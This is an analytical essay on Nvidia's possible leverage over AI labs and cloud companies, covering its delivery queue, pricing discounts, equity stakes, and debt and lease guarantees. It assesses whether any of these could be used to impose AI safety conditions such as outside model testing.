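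The swap suggests that Nvidia let X take Tesla's place in line at the request of Musk, who ran both companies. It was his decision, so it doesn't prove that Nvidia plays favorites. But Tesla and X had different shareholders, and a third company that ordered the week after Tesla might reasonably have expected to be next. If affiliated companies can trade places in line, a safety condition that sanctions one of them will fail unless the sanction covers the others. Fortune said in September 2024 that it was not known whether Musk gets better treatment than other customers. He had reportedly brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online in about three months, and a customer who builds that fast would do well under the readiness exception without any favors.

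Rivals make a more serious accusation, that Nvidia retaliates against customers who deal with its competitors. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip company Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* that many potential customers would deny having met with Groq if Nvidia found out, because they feared their Nvidia orders would take longer. Ross spoke on the record, but he was describing other people's fears and competing for their business. He joined Nvidia after it licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. Nvidia has responded to such complaints by saying that customers are free to choose whatever works best for them. Competition authorities have also asked about retaliation.

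Nvidia's treatment of its largest customers is evidence against a simple policy of punishing those who turn to rival chips. Google and Amazon make the most important rival chips for training, yet Google Cloud was among the first to run Vera Rubin racks, and Amazon agreed in August 2026 to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs. But Nvidia has strong reason not to offend customers that large. Smaller cloud companies have more to fear, which might keep them from buying elsewhere even if Nvidia has never delayed an order to punish a customer for doing so. A safety condition could likewise work without Nvidia ever penalizing a customer, as long as customers believed that it would.

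Most recently, the *Journal* reported that Huang said in Berlin that he could give the neoclouds' capacity to Musk. Its sources were anonymous, but two of them were in the room. If Huang meant it literally, orders already in the queue don't guarantee much. He may just have been exasperated with customers who he thought charged too little. Even if he was bluffing, the remark suggests that Nvidia has some choice about the order of delivery.

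The evidence supports a queue with exceptions better than a strict queue or a system of personal favors. Order dates, promised delivery dates and actual delivery dates would settle the question, but nobody has published them. With those dates for a few hundred orders, an auditor could work out how often Nvidia departs from first in, first out, and for which customers.

### Why Nvidia might favor neoclouds

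Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Nvidia's chips but also design their own. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius have no chips of their own to switch to. They buy Nvidia's by the hundreds of thousands and compete with those three companies for tenants, as Gioino explains.

In an invented example, Nvidia has 50,000 GPUs and can sell them at the same price to a hyperscaler or a neocloud. It expects the hyperscaler to order only 25,000 next time, because the hyperscaler will use its own chips for the other half. The neocloud would order another 50,000 if it stayed in business, and Nvidia puts the chance of that at 80%, so its expected next order is 40,000. The neocloud is therefore worth more to Nvidia over time, but the preference would reverse if its chance of survival fell below 50%.

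Bargaining power is another reason. Patel put the five largest hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue at 60% in April 2026. A customer that accounts for a tenth of a supplier's revenue can demand better terms, especially if the supplier has nobody else to sell to. Neoclouds give Nvidia other buyers and let labs rent Nvidia chips from a company that isn't trying to sell them TPUs or Trainium.

The share of Nvidia's data-center revenue that comes from buyers other than hyperscalers is growing, which is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it. Nvidia may have favored those buyers, but it's also possible that neoclouds ordered earlier or that hyperscalers filled more of their buildings with their own chips.

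By October 2026 Nvidia had more than $170 billion at risk supporting neoclouds, according to a press report summarized in Dina's *Huang* (2026). That month The Information asked, in *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*, how many young cloud companies the market and Nvidia could support. Backing a neocloud's debts gives Nvidia another reason to deliver chips to it first, because the neocloud can then start renting them out and repaying its loans sooner.

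Huang says Nvidia doesn't pick winners. He told Patel that doing so isn't Nvidia's job and that it would probably get it wrong. When Nvidia started, he said, there were 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, and anyone ranking their chances would have put Nvidia near the bottom because its first design was a mistake, yet it was the only one to survive. He concluded that Nvidia should either leave companies to take care of themselves or take care of all of them.

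This is a decent argument about investment, which is what he was discussing, since Nvidia can buy shares in five labs as easily as in one. It works less well for scarce chips, because a GPU delivered to one customer in March is unavailable to the others. Huang told a conference in September 2024 that delivery is "really emotional for people" because it directly affects their revenue and competitiveness, Fortune reported. A supplier can also help neoclouds as a group compete with the hyperscalers without picking a winner among the neoclouds.

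A supplier that adjusts its deliveries to shape the market can't easily object to a safety condition on the grounds that it only fills orders in turn. But Nvidia would be reluctant to impose a condition that drove tenants away from neoclouds, because it has worked hard to keep those companies in business.

### What a fixed price gives away

If Nvidia doesn't sell to the highest bidder, the customers it does choose get something valuable. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and charges $40,000 for each, but could raise the price to $55,000 and still sell all of them. These are invented prices. The chosen buyers then receive:

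100,000 × ($55,000 − $40,000) = $1.5 billion

Nvidia takes in $4 billion when it could have taken in $5.5 billion. A cloud company that gets 20,000 of the chips pays $300 million less than the market would bear. Economists call this saving a scarcity rent, but "discount" is clearer here because it has nothing to do with the rent on a data center.

The discount doesn't necessarily reach the lab. If the cloud company rents out its GPUs at the going rate, the lab pays the same as if the chips had cost $55,000, and the cloud company keeps the difference. There are signs that neoclouds could do this in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* (2026), some had so much demand that customers' advance payments could cover the whole cost of a cluster. In that market the cloud company would worry about losing its cheap chips, while the lab would worry mainly about delays.

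Huang's reason for leaving $1.5 billion to customers is that Nvidia should be dependable, which makes sense because customers commit themselves years ahead. If a neocloud had promised a lab 20,000 GPUs at a fixed rate and Nvidia then raised the price of each by $15,000, to $55,000, before delivery, the neocloud would owe an extra $300 million. After that, it would either demand a binding price from Nvidia or stop making promises to labs.

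A higher price also gives customers more reason to design their own chips. A hyperscaler that buys 200,000 GPUs a year would pay $3 billion more a year at $55,000 each than at $40,000, and that money could fund a lot of chip design. An auction might also send most of the chips to the few richest bidders, most of which are working on replacements for Nvidia's chips.

Buyers may resent a price increase even when they can afford it. In a 1986 survey, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of respondents considered it unfair. Cloud companies are more calculating than individual shoppers, but they also have more ways to retaliate against a supplier.

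A less flattering reason to keep the price low is that it gives customers an incentive to stay on good terms with Nvidia. A price of $55,000 would eliminate the line, so customers waiting to buy at $40,000 have a $15,000 discount per chip to lose. None of the evidence shows that Nvidia set its prices for this purpose, but the discount would have this effect regardless.

Nvidia's price is also less fixed than Huang suggested. He told Patel that other chip companies change their prices when demand rises, "but we just don't". But by late 2026 Nvidia had set price increases for the start of its next fiscal year. He could reply that Nvidia was still honoring existing quotes, or that memory had become more expensive. Revenue shares are harder to reconcile with a single price for everyone. If Nvidia quoted a neocloud and a hyperscaler $40,000 per chip, and the neocloud also paid it $5,000 in rental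 income over each chip's life, Nvidia would make $45,000 per chip from the neocloud and $40,000 from the hyperscaler. It would have raised the neocloud's price without changing the quote, and would have another reason to serve the neocloud first.

If a buyer could get the same chips elsewhere at the market price, the discount roughly limits what Nvidia could ask for in return. In the example, a buyer of 20,000 chips would accept a safety condition that cost it up to $300 million. If the required tests and security measures cost $50 million, the buyer would still save $250 million compared with refusing and paying $55,000 per chip. A buyer that couldn't find the chips elsewhere at any price would accept an even more expensive condition, because refusing would also delay it by months. If the shortage ended and the market price fell to $40,000, the discount would disappear, and a buyer could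 refuse even a cheap condition and order from someone else.

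## Nvidia's shares in AI labs

Shares could give Nvidia influence over a lab even after the chip shortage ends, because a shareholder may have a vote or a board seat. By late 2026 Nvidia had bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Its influence, if any, over how these labs train and test models depends on terms that coverage of the deals often leaves out.

### How to read an investment deal

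"Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab" can mean that Nvidia has sent the money, that it has signed a contract to send it, or that the two companies plan to negotiate such a contract. If the wording is "up to $10 billion", the figure is a maximum. Nvidia's quarterly cash flow statement shows what it paid for shares, but only as one total for all the companies it invests in.

Many of these deals also involve chips. In some, Nvidia pays only after the lab has installed a certain amount of Nvidia equipment. In others, the companies just announce an investment and a chip purchase on the same day. Only the first kind of deal gives Nvidia a contractual reason to hold back money.

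The percentage that an investor gets depends on the size of the whole funding round:

share of the company = amount invested ÷ (value before the round + all new money in the round)

The value before the round is the pre-money valuation, and the sum in parentheses is the post-money valuation. An investor that puts $10 billion into a $50 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $150 billion gets 5% of the lab. If the lab later sells new shares that make up a tenth of the new total, the investor's stake falls to 4.5%.

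The percentage of a lab that an investor owns is a poor guide to its influence, because companies can sell shares without votes and a small investor can negotiate special rights. A board seat lets the investor's nominee vote on large decisions, such as the budget for a training run, although a director has to act in the lab's interest and not Nvidia's. An information right obliges the lab to send the investor certain documents, which are usually financial accounts but could include the results of safety tests. Investors' vetoes typically cover decisions such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs, and a veto over the release of a model would be highly unusual.

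### OpenAI

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, releasing the money as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI just days after pledging $5 billion* (2025). Reuters, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that Nvidia would receive non-voting shares.

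The plan works out to $10 billion per gigawatt. At $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, each payment would have covered a quarter of what OpenAI or its cloud companies spent on Nvidia's equipment. For OpenAI, this would have been much like getting a 25% discount in exchange for shares.

Nvidia described the plan more cautiously in its quarterly filing than in its November 2025 results announcement. The announcement listed the 10-gigawatt partnership with OpenAI among the quarter's highlights, with no warning there that the investment might not happen. The filing stated that there was "no assurance that any investment will be completed". In December Kress told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement, as Roytburg reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (2025).

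Nvidia and OpenAI never signed one. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that they had abandoned the plan in favor of a $30 billion share purchase, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) confirmed the $30 billion as part of a $110 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon pledged $50 billion and the Japanese investment company SoftBank another $30 billion. Converge Digest reported that OpenAI also secured 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, 3 for running models and 2 for training them.

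At the announcement, the post-money valuation was $840 billion, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*, and Nvidia's share would have been 3.6%. More investors then joined. OpenAI put the final total at $122 billion, which AI Catalog, an online directory, also noted. On those terms Nvidia's share comes to:

$30 billion ÷ ($730 billion + $122 billion) = 3.5%

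Nvidia had also invested in OpenAI's October 2024 round, reportedly $100 million, but that adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to its stake. If Nvidia had invested the full $100 billion at an average post-money valuation of $852 billion, it would have owned about 12% of OpenAI.

It's less clear when Nvidia paid. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) describes the $30 billion as money that Nvidia put into OpenAI in late February. But Nvidia probably still owed part of it in July, judging by its filing for the quarter that ended that month. Its holdings in private companies grew by $17.9 billion in net additions between late January and late April, too little to include a full $30 billion payment unless it also sold large holdings. Over the six months to July 26, the additions came to $31.0 billion, which would leave only $1 billion for every other private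 company Nvidia invested in if OpenAI had received the full $30 billion. In July, Nvidia also listed $25 billion in promised share purchases, $18 billion of it due by the end of January 2027.

### Staged payments as leverage

The $100 billion plan would have given Nvidia up to ten occasions to release or withhold money, and the companies could have added a safety condition to each. For example, Nvidia might have withheld $10 billion from OpenAI until the next gigawatt was running and an outside tester had confirmed that it had examined the models trained on the previous gigawatt.

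The announcement mentioned no such condition, and its payment trigger could have worked against safety. Nvidia would have paid when OpenAI deployed more chips, so pausing construction to deal with a dangerous model would have delayed OpenAI's funding. Nvidia's leverage would also have declined with each payment, and after nine it would have had only one left to withhold. OpenAI might have managed without the money, since other investors contributed $92 billion to the round that replaced the plan.

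With a plain share purchase, Nvidia can't get its money back if OpenAI skips a safety test. Selling the shares wouldn't hurt OpenAI unless the sale made other investors nervous. A safety condition would have some force if Nvidia still owed an installment, because Nvidia could withhold it. Amazon split its $50 billion into $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met, which shows that large investors in the same round could get staged terms. Nvidia's filing describes its remaining commitments, including those to AI model makers, as "subject to certain contingencies", but it doesn't specify the contingencies, which may be routine, such as a regulator's approval.

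The abandoned plan might also have given Nvidia a direct sales contract with OpenAI. In December 2025 OpenAI still got Nvidia's chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and Kress said that OpenAI "does want to go direct". A direct contract could have been more useful than the shares for setting a safety condition, because it would have removed the companies in between. Nvidia has since gained a different contractual link to OpenAI by guaranteeing some of its data-center leases.

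### Anthropic

Anthropic's deal with Nvidia and Microsoft dates from November 18, 2025. Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud and to contract for up to a gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia's systems. Anthropic and Nvidia also agreed to work together on engineering.

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic can return to Nvidia through Microsoft, because Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips. But unlike the OpenAI letter, the announcement didn't tie Nvidia's investment to how much capacity Anthropic used. If Anthropic used less than a gigawatt, the published terms wouldn't entitle Nvidia to withhold anything, though the private contract may.

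In February 2026 Anthropic closed a $30 billion round at a post-money valuation of $380 billion and said the round included part of the money from Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic didn't say how much, and neither did Nvidia when it mentioned the investment in its results announcement that month. At that valuation, Nvidia's full $10 billion would buy 2.6% of Anthropic. Any part that Nvidia invested at the valuation of about $350 billion reported in November would have bought a slightly larger share, and later rounds will have reduced the percentage.

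Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a large early payment to Anthropic. Nvidia spent $4.95 billion on shares of all kinds in the nine months to October 2025, but put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds over the full fiscal year, according to The Next Web's summary of its annual report. It must therefore have spent at least $12.5 billion of that in the three months after October, when the Anthropic deal took place. However, Nvidia described the money as mainly for early-stage startups, and Anthropic is hardly one.

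### xAI and SpaceX

xAI named Nvidia as a strategic investor in a $6 billion round in December 2024 and again in a $20 billion round in January 2026. It didn't disclose Nvidia's contribution to either.

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that a separate company would raise about $20 billion, buy Nvidia's chips and lease them to xAI for five years. Up to $12.5 billion would be debt, secured on the chips instead of on xAI's assets, and Nvidia would contribute as much as $2 billion of the rest. The first deal to become public was smaller. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that it had led a $3.5 billion financing for a fund buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, to lease to xAI. Valor Equity Partners, an early backer of Musk's companies, managed the fund, and Nvidia was an anchor investor.

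This fund might offer a better route to a safety condition than shares in xAI would, because it owns the chips and can write rules about their use into the lease. But a manager runs such a fund, not its investors, and equipment leases normally let the owner take the chips back for missed payments, not for skipped safety tests. Nvidia would have had to ask for a safety condition before it invested.

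Nvidia's direct stake in xAI has since become a stake in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired xAI in February 2026 in exchange for SpaceX shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX later listed on the stock market. By June 30 Nvidia's holding was worth $21 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026). On September 30 Nvidia held 130.5 million shares, up 7.7 million from three months earlier, according to EconoTimes's *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026).

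The $21 billion is the shares' market value, not what Nvidia paid for them. Nvidia presumably received some of the shares in exchange for its xAI stake, but it may have bought others separately. At the $1.25 trillion combined valuation used in the merger, $21 billion would be 1.7% of SpaceX, and less if the market valued the company more highly in June. Because Musk controls SpaceX and xAI is only one of its businesses, a 1.7% shareholder who objected to a training run would probably have even less influence there than at a separate AI lab.

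### Mistral

Mistral, the smallest of the four, lets anyone download many of its models. Nvidia took part in its €600 million round in June 2024 and its €1.7 billion round in September 2025. Neither company disclosed how much Nvidia invested. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, provided €1.3 billion of the second round, leaving €400 million for everyone else. At a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, Nvidia can't have bought more than about 3.4% in that round, and it probably bought much less because several other investors took part.

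Nvidia's joint projects with Mistral involve it more closely than its shares do. In July 2024 the companies released Mistral NeMo, a language model that they built together and trained on 3,072 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In June 2025 they announced a cloud service that Mistral would run on 18,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. In March 2026 Nvidia made Mistral a founding member of a group of companies developing open models and said the two would build the group's first model together. Nvidia can directly influence training and testing when it helps develop a model. That influence comes from its engineers and computing capacity, though, and doesn't extend to models that Mistral trains alone.

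| Lab | Pledge or known investment | Approximate share | Link to chips | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 billion share purchase, probably not fully paid by July 2026 | 3.5% | 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, secured alongside the round | OpenAI and Converge Digest, February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, amount paid undisclosed | Up to about 2.6% | Up to 1 gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia systems | Companies' announcement, November 2025; Anthropic, February 2026 |
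| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Undisclosed sums in two rounds, and up to $2 billion reported for a leasing company | Up to about 1.7% of SpaceX | Leased Nvidia chips | Bloomberg, October 2025; Fortune, August 2026 |
| Mistral | Undisclosed sums in two rounds | At most 3.4% from the second round | Joint models and a cloud service on Nvidia chips | Mistral, June 2024 and September 2025 |

The shares are as of the round or date in the text, and any new shares issued since then would have diluted them.

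### Total spending on shares

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026). It spent $61.2 billion buying back its own shares in the same period. The $58.1 billion is money Nvidia has actually paid, but far from all of it went to labs. Nvidia also invests in cloud companies and in suppliers such as Corning, which makes optical fiber for data centers.

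Other totals measure different things. CNBC counted more than $40 billion in commitments in the first four months of 2026, including some maximum amounts, such as "up to" $3.2 billion for Corning. In its filing, Nvidia valued its equity investments at $99 billion as of July 2026. This accounting value rises when a lab sells shares to someone else at a higher price, even if Nvidia pays nothing more. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion in gains on its holdings in the first half of the fiscal year.

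On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. The deal would give Nvidia full control of the platform, so it could refuse to host models without published safety tests. But Huang promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the platform would go on supporting open models "from every model builder" and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips. A hosting rule also wouldn't cover the models that matter most for a safety condition, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their most capable models for download.

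### Why Nvidia invests

Huang told Patel in April 2026 that Nvidia should do "as much as needed, as little as possible". He said it preferred to leave financing to others. OpenAI was an exception because it needed $30 billion before it could go public, and Huang believed it would become an even more important company.

Huang gave two reasons for leaving Anthropic's early funding to Google and Amazon. He said he hadn't understood that venture capital wouldn't be enough, and that even if he had, Nvidia wasn't in a position to invest the $5 billion to $10 billion a lab needed. Patel objected that Nvidia had the cash. Huang replied that Nvidia had invested as soon as it could, and that such an investment hadn't been in its "sensibility".

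The first reason is more convincing. When Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia was midway through a quarter in which it earned $9.2 billion in profit. It had also backed two smaller model developers, Inflection and Cohere, that summer. So Nvidia seems to have had the money and some experience of investing in labs, but not to have realized yet that a chip supplier should invest billions in one. Huang said he wouldn't make the same mistake again.

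Huang wanted the labs to grow and to use Nvidia's chips, and none of his reasons for investing involved supervising them. A supplier with those aims has little incentive to bargain for safety rights. Nvidia may also have few chances left to ask for them. In March 2026 Huang told an investor conference that the $30 billion might be Nvidia's last investment in OpenAI before a stock market listing, and that Nvidia's investment in Anthropic would probably be its last there.

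### What rights the shares give

No known public document gives Nvidia a say over training or safety at any of the four labs. The announcements deal with money, chips and engineering. The notes to Nvidia's July 2026 accounts list its investments and commitments but don't mention a board seat, a veto or a right to see safety tests. Shareholder agreements are usually confidential, so Nvidia may have unpublished rights, but any such rights are more likely to concern its finances than the labs' models.

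The structure of the two largest labs makes it less likely that Nvidia holds an undisclosed safety veto. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company in which Nvidia bought shares. A foundation committee can also halt the release of a model, under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no shares in the company can elect a majority of the board. Both arrangements exist partly to keep investors from controlling such decisions.

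Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seats or observer rights, according to court documents reported by the *New York Times* in March 2025. Google had invested far earlier than Nvidia and supplied many of Anthropic's chips, so Nvidia is unlikely to have obtained much more with a stake of less than 3%. ASML got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, an advisory body, but it had bought about 11% of the company. Mistral announced nothing similar for Nvidia.

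Delaware law may give Nvidia one weak right that it didn't have to negotiate. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue if directors fail to do so. Nvidia's 3.5% of OpenAI would qualify unless later rounds have diluted it heavily or Nvidia has waived the right. It is unclear whether its stake in Anthropic would qualify. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that isn't plainly unreasonable. It would also pit Nvidia against one of its largest customers, and the lab would probably have released the disputed model before a court ruled.

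## Nvidia's stakes in cloud companies and its guarantees of their debts and leases

Nvidia has more influence over a cloud company whose debt it guarantees than over a lab in which it owns 3% of the shares. Without the guarantee, the cloud company may not get the loan it needs to buy the chips.

### How a backstop gets a neocloud its loan

A neocloud has to pay for a cluster before anyone rents it, so it borrows most of the cost. A five-year contract with Microsoft assures the lender of rental income, but a neocloud that plans to rent GPUs to startups for a few months at a time can't say what the GPUs will earn in the fourth year. Many lenders refuse to lend to a neocloud without long-term contracts, and others charge it far more.

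Nishball and colleagues put the interest rate on CoreWeave's ordinary five-year bonds, which have no strong tenant behind them, at about 10% in July 2026. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan that relied on a commitment from Meta, whose own bonds paid about 5%. Meta's commitment therefore saved CoreWeave about $41 million a year in interest for each $1 billion it borrowed.

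With a backstop, Nvidia takes Meta's place. It promises the neocloud a minimum price per GPU-hour, usually for six years, at rates the two companies fix in advance. The lender relies on Nvidia's credit rating and checks whether the neocloud could repay the loan if Nvidia were its only customer. If so, it lends 70% to 80% of the cost, and the neocloud's shareholders provide the rest. The neocloud buys the chips and looks for tenants who will pay more than the minimum, and Nvidia takes part of the difference.

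Nishball and colleagues illustrate this with a minimum that starts at $3.68 per GPU-hour and averages $2.36 over the six years. At that average, Nvidia would pay $413 million a year if it had to rent a whole cluster of 20,000 GPUs. If power, space and staff cost the neocloud $150 million a year, it would have $263 million left. Lenders want that remainder to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, so the neocloud could afford payments of roughly $200 million a year. At 7% interest, those payments would repay a loan of about $950 million over six years. The running costs and the interest rate are invented, but a loan of that size is plausible for 20,000 GPUs.

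The first year of the same cluster shows how the income is divided. Outside customers pay $6.75 per GPU-hour, the rate that SemiAnalysis modeled for a one-year rental, and Nvidia takes 40% of whatever exceeds $3.68. For each GPU-hour that a customer rents, Nvidia gets:

40% × ($6.75 − $3.68) = $1.23

The neocloud keeps the other $5.52. For each hour that nobody else rents, Nvidia pays it $3.68.

| First year, 20,000 GPUs | Fully rented | Half rented | Not rented |
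|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers pay | $1,183 million | $591 million | $0 |
| Nvidia pays for unsold hours | $0 | $322 million | $645 million |
| Nvidia's share of the rent | $215 million | $108 million | $0 |
| The neocloud keeps | $967 million | $806 million | $645 million |
| Nvidia's net result | +$215 million | −$215 million | −$645 million |

Nvidia breaks even when customers rent about 75% of the cluster. It can also use the hours it pays for, and it has already profited from selling the chips.

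The half-rented column assumes that Nvidia covers each unsold GPU separately. If it guaranteed only the cluster's total income, it would owe $53 million, because customers would already pay $591 million of the $645 million minimum. Nvidia's filing for the July quarter fits separate coverage better, since its commitments shrink as other customers use the capacity. But each neocloud negotiates its own terms, and some may differ.

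Nobody plans for the empty cluster in the last column. It would leave the neocloud about $60 million a year for six years after running costs and loan payments. That total is little more than the roughly $300 million its shareholders would have put in. The lender would be repaid but the owners would make almost nothing, so the neocloud has a strong reason to look for tenants.

The minimum does make it cheaper for a neocloud to turn a tenant away. If a lab that rented half of this cluster refused a safety test and had to leave, the neocloud would lose $161 million in the first year, the difference between the first two columns. Without a backstop, it would lose $591 million unless it found another tenant. With the backstop, a neocloud might therefore agree to enforce a safety condition that it would otherwise refuse.

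Nvidia couldn't penalize a neocloud by withdrawing its backstop, because a lender that relies on Nvidia's promise won't accept a clause that cancels it when one of the neocloud's tenants skips a test. A larger revenue share would be a safer penalty. Raising it from 40% to 60% would cost the fully rented cluster another $108 million a year without changing the minimum that protects the lender. But the neocloud could take its next cluster to AMD, which has offered cloud companies backstops since 2025, according to Nishball and colleagues.

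### CoreWeave

CoreWeave started out mining cryptocurrency with Nvidia's chips and became the largest neocloud. Nvidia, its chip supplier, first bought shares in the company in April 2023, reportedly for $100 million. Nvidia also became a customer that month, when it signed a general agreement to rent computing capacity from CoreWeave.

Nvidia helped again when CoreWeave went public in March 2025. Investor demand was weaker than CoreWeave had hoped, so the company cut the price to $40 a share. Nvidia ordered $250 million of the $1.5 billion offering. By mid-2025 it owned about 24 million CoreWeave shares.

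In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a new order under the 2023 agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion. If CoreWeave's own customers don't fill its data centers, Nvidia has to buy the unsold capacity until April 2032. Nvidia may end up paying much less than $6.3 billion, depending on CoreWeave's sales. The disclosure didn't mention a revenue share, which Nvidia introduced more widely the following summer.

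Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026, at $87.20 each, which added about 23 million shares and nearly doubled its holding. The two companies also said they would speed up CoreWeave's plan to build more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, with Nvidia using its financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings. Nvidia listed this among that quarter's highlights.

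CoreWeave can spend the $2 billion from this share purchase on Nvidia's chips, so critics of circular financing often cite the deal. The money would cover about 1% of the cost of 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems, which would be $200 billion at Nvidia's estimate of $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt. CoreWeave has to borrow most of the rest, so Nvidia's effect on what lenders will offer is worth far more to it than the cash.

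The extent of Nvidia's later support is less clear. By July 2026 it had guaranteed leases for several neoclouds and promised others a minimum income, but its filing doesn't name the companies. Lenders may rely on Nvidia's backing for some of CoreWeave's projects, as the investor told Gioino, but the Meta loan shows that CoreWeave can also borrow on the strength of its customers.

CoreWeave matters for a safety condition because it rents computing capacity to OpenAI, a frontier lab. By September 2025, OpenAI had signed contracts with CoreWeave worth up to $22.4 billion. If Nvidia had asked for a safety clause before it bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares, CoreWeave could have included one in later contracts with OpenAI, though OpenAI could then have taken its business to Microsoft or Oracle.

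### Six smaller neoclouds

Nvidia has backed other neoclouds in similar ways, usually with less money. It joined a $480 million funding round for Lambda in February 2025. Later that year, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to rent 18,000 of its GPUs back from Lambda for $1.5 billion over several years. Nvidia also took part in Nebius's $700 million share sale in December 2024 and committed another $2 billion in March 2026. In September 2025, it joined a $1.1 billion round for the British company Nscale.

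In May 2026, IREN, a former bitcoin miner, gave Nvidia the right to buy up to 30 million of its shares at $70 each. Press totals often count the full $2.1 billion as an investment, but Nvidia pays only if it exercises the right, which it will want to do only if the shares are worth more than $70.

When Nvidia introduced backstops with a revenue share, it named Sharon AI in Australia and Firmus, which is building in Indonesia, among the first companies to get one. Sharon AI is installing up to 40,000 GPUs, and Nvidia has promised a minimum of $4.88 billion over six years, or about $2.33 per GPU-hour. Firmus plans up to 170,000 GPUs and expects $25 billion to $30 billion from customers over six years. If all its GPUs ran for the full six years, that would be $2.80 to $3.36 per GPU-hour, not far above Sharon AI's minimum.

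Neither company has published enough to show how Nvidia's total commitments are divided. But if Firmus had the same minimum as Sharon AI for all 170,000 GPUs, Nvidia's promise to it would be worth about $21 billion. The two promises would then make up more than two-thirds of the $36 billion in such commitments that Nvidia reported in July.

These clusters are a poor way to impose safety conditions on a frontier lab. Nvidia designed the program for startups, enterprises and other customers that can't sign the long contracts lenders prefer, and OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from hyperscalers. A safety condition in Sharon AI's backstop would mostly bind companies that run or adapt existing models, unless a frontier lab moved to Sharon AI because other clouds had turned it away. Preventing that move would be useful, but only once a condition covered the larger clouds.

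### The guarantee of OpenAI's leases

Nvidia's largest guarantee involves a frontier lab, OpenAI. On August 17, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would support a data-center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned partly by SoftBank and OpenAI, will build the data centers and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

The guarantee protects SB Energy as landlord and, indirectly, the lenders financing its construction. If OpenAI defaults in certain ways, Nvidia must cover what the filing calls "defined portions of lease and power payments", up to a total of $105 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the guarantee more broadly, as covering data-center, power and transmission costs. OpenAI's rent presumably pays for much of that construction, but the filing states explicitly that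 Nvidia isn't liable for the full cost of the site.

Almost none of this is in force yet. SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, and Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally starts when OpenAI's lease on it does. Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in January 2028. If the phases were equal, each would add at most $11.7 billion, so a default after three had opened would expose Nvidia to at most $35 billion, minus any reduction from the rent OpenAI had already paid. Each guarantee lasts until the lease ends, unless OpenAI first earns a satisfactory credit rating.

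Nvidia published the form of the guarantee alongside its filing, with some passages blacked out. The form mentions an "Assumption Option" for Nvidia, and a clause on amendments refers to lease terms that Nvidia would have to comply with if it used this option. The option therefore probably allows Nvidia to take over OpenAI's lease after a default. Nvidia could then put another customer in the buildings to recover some of the rent. It would also be allowed to enter the buildings to inspect or remove equipment, but only equipment that it owns. The document doesn't give it a general right to take away OpenAI's chips.

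In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. The guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts, so at $40 billion per gigawatt, the first set of equipment would bring Nvidia about $170 billion. Chips wear out or become obsolete long before a 20-year lease ends, and Huang said OpenAI could upgrade the site "repeatedly with each new generation".

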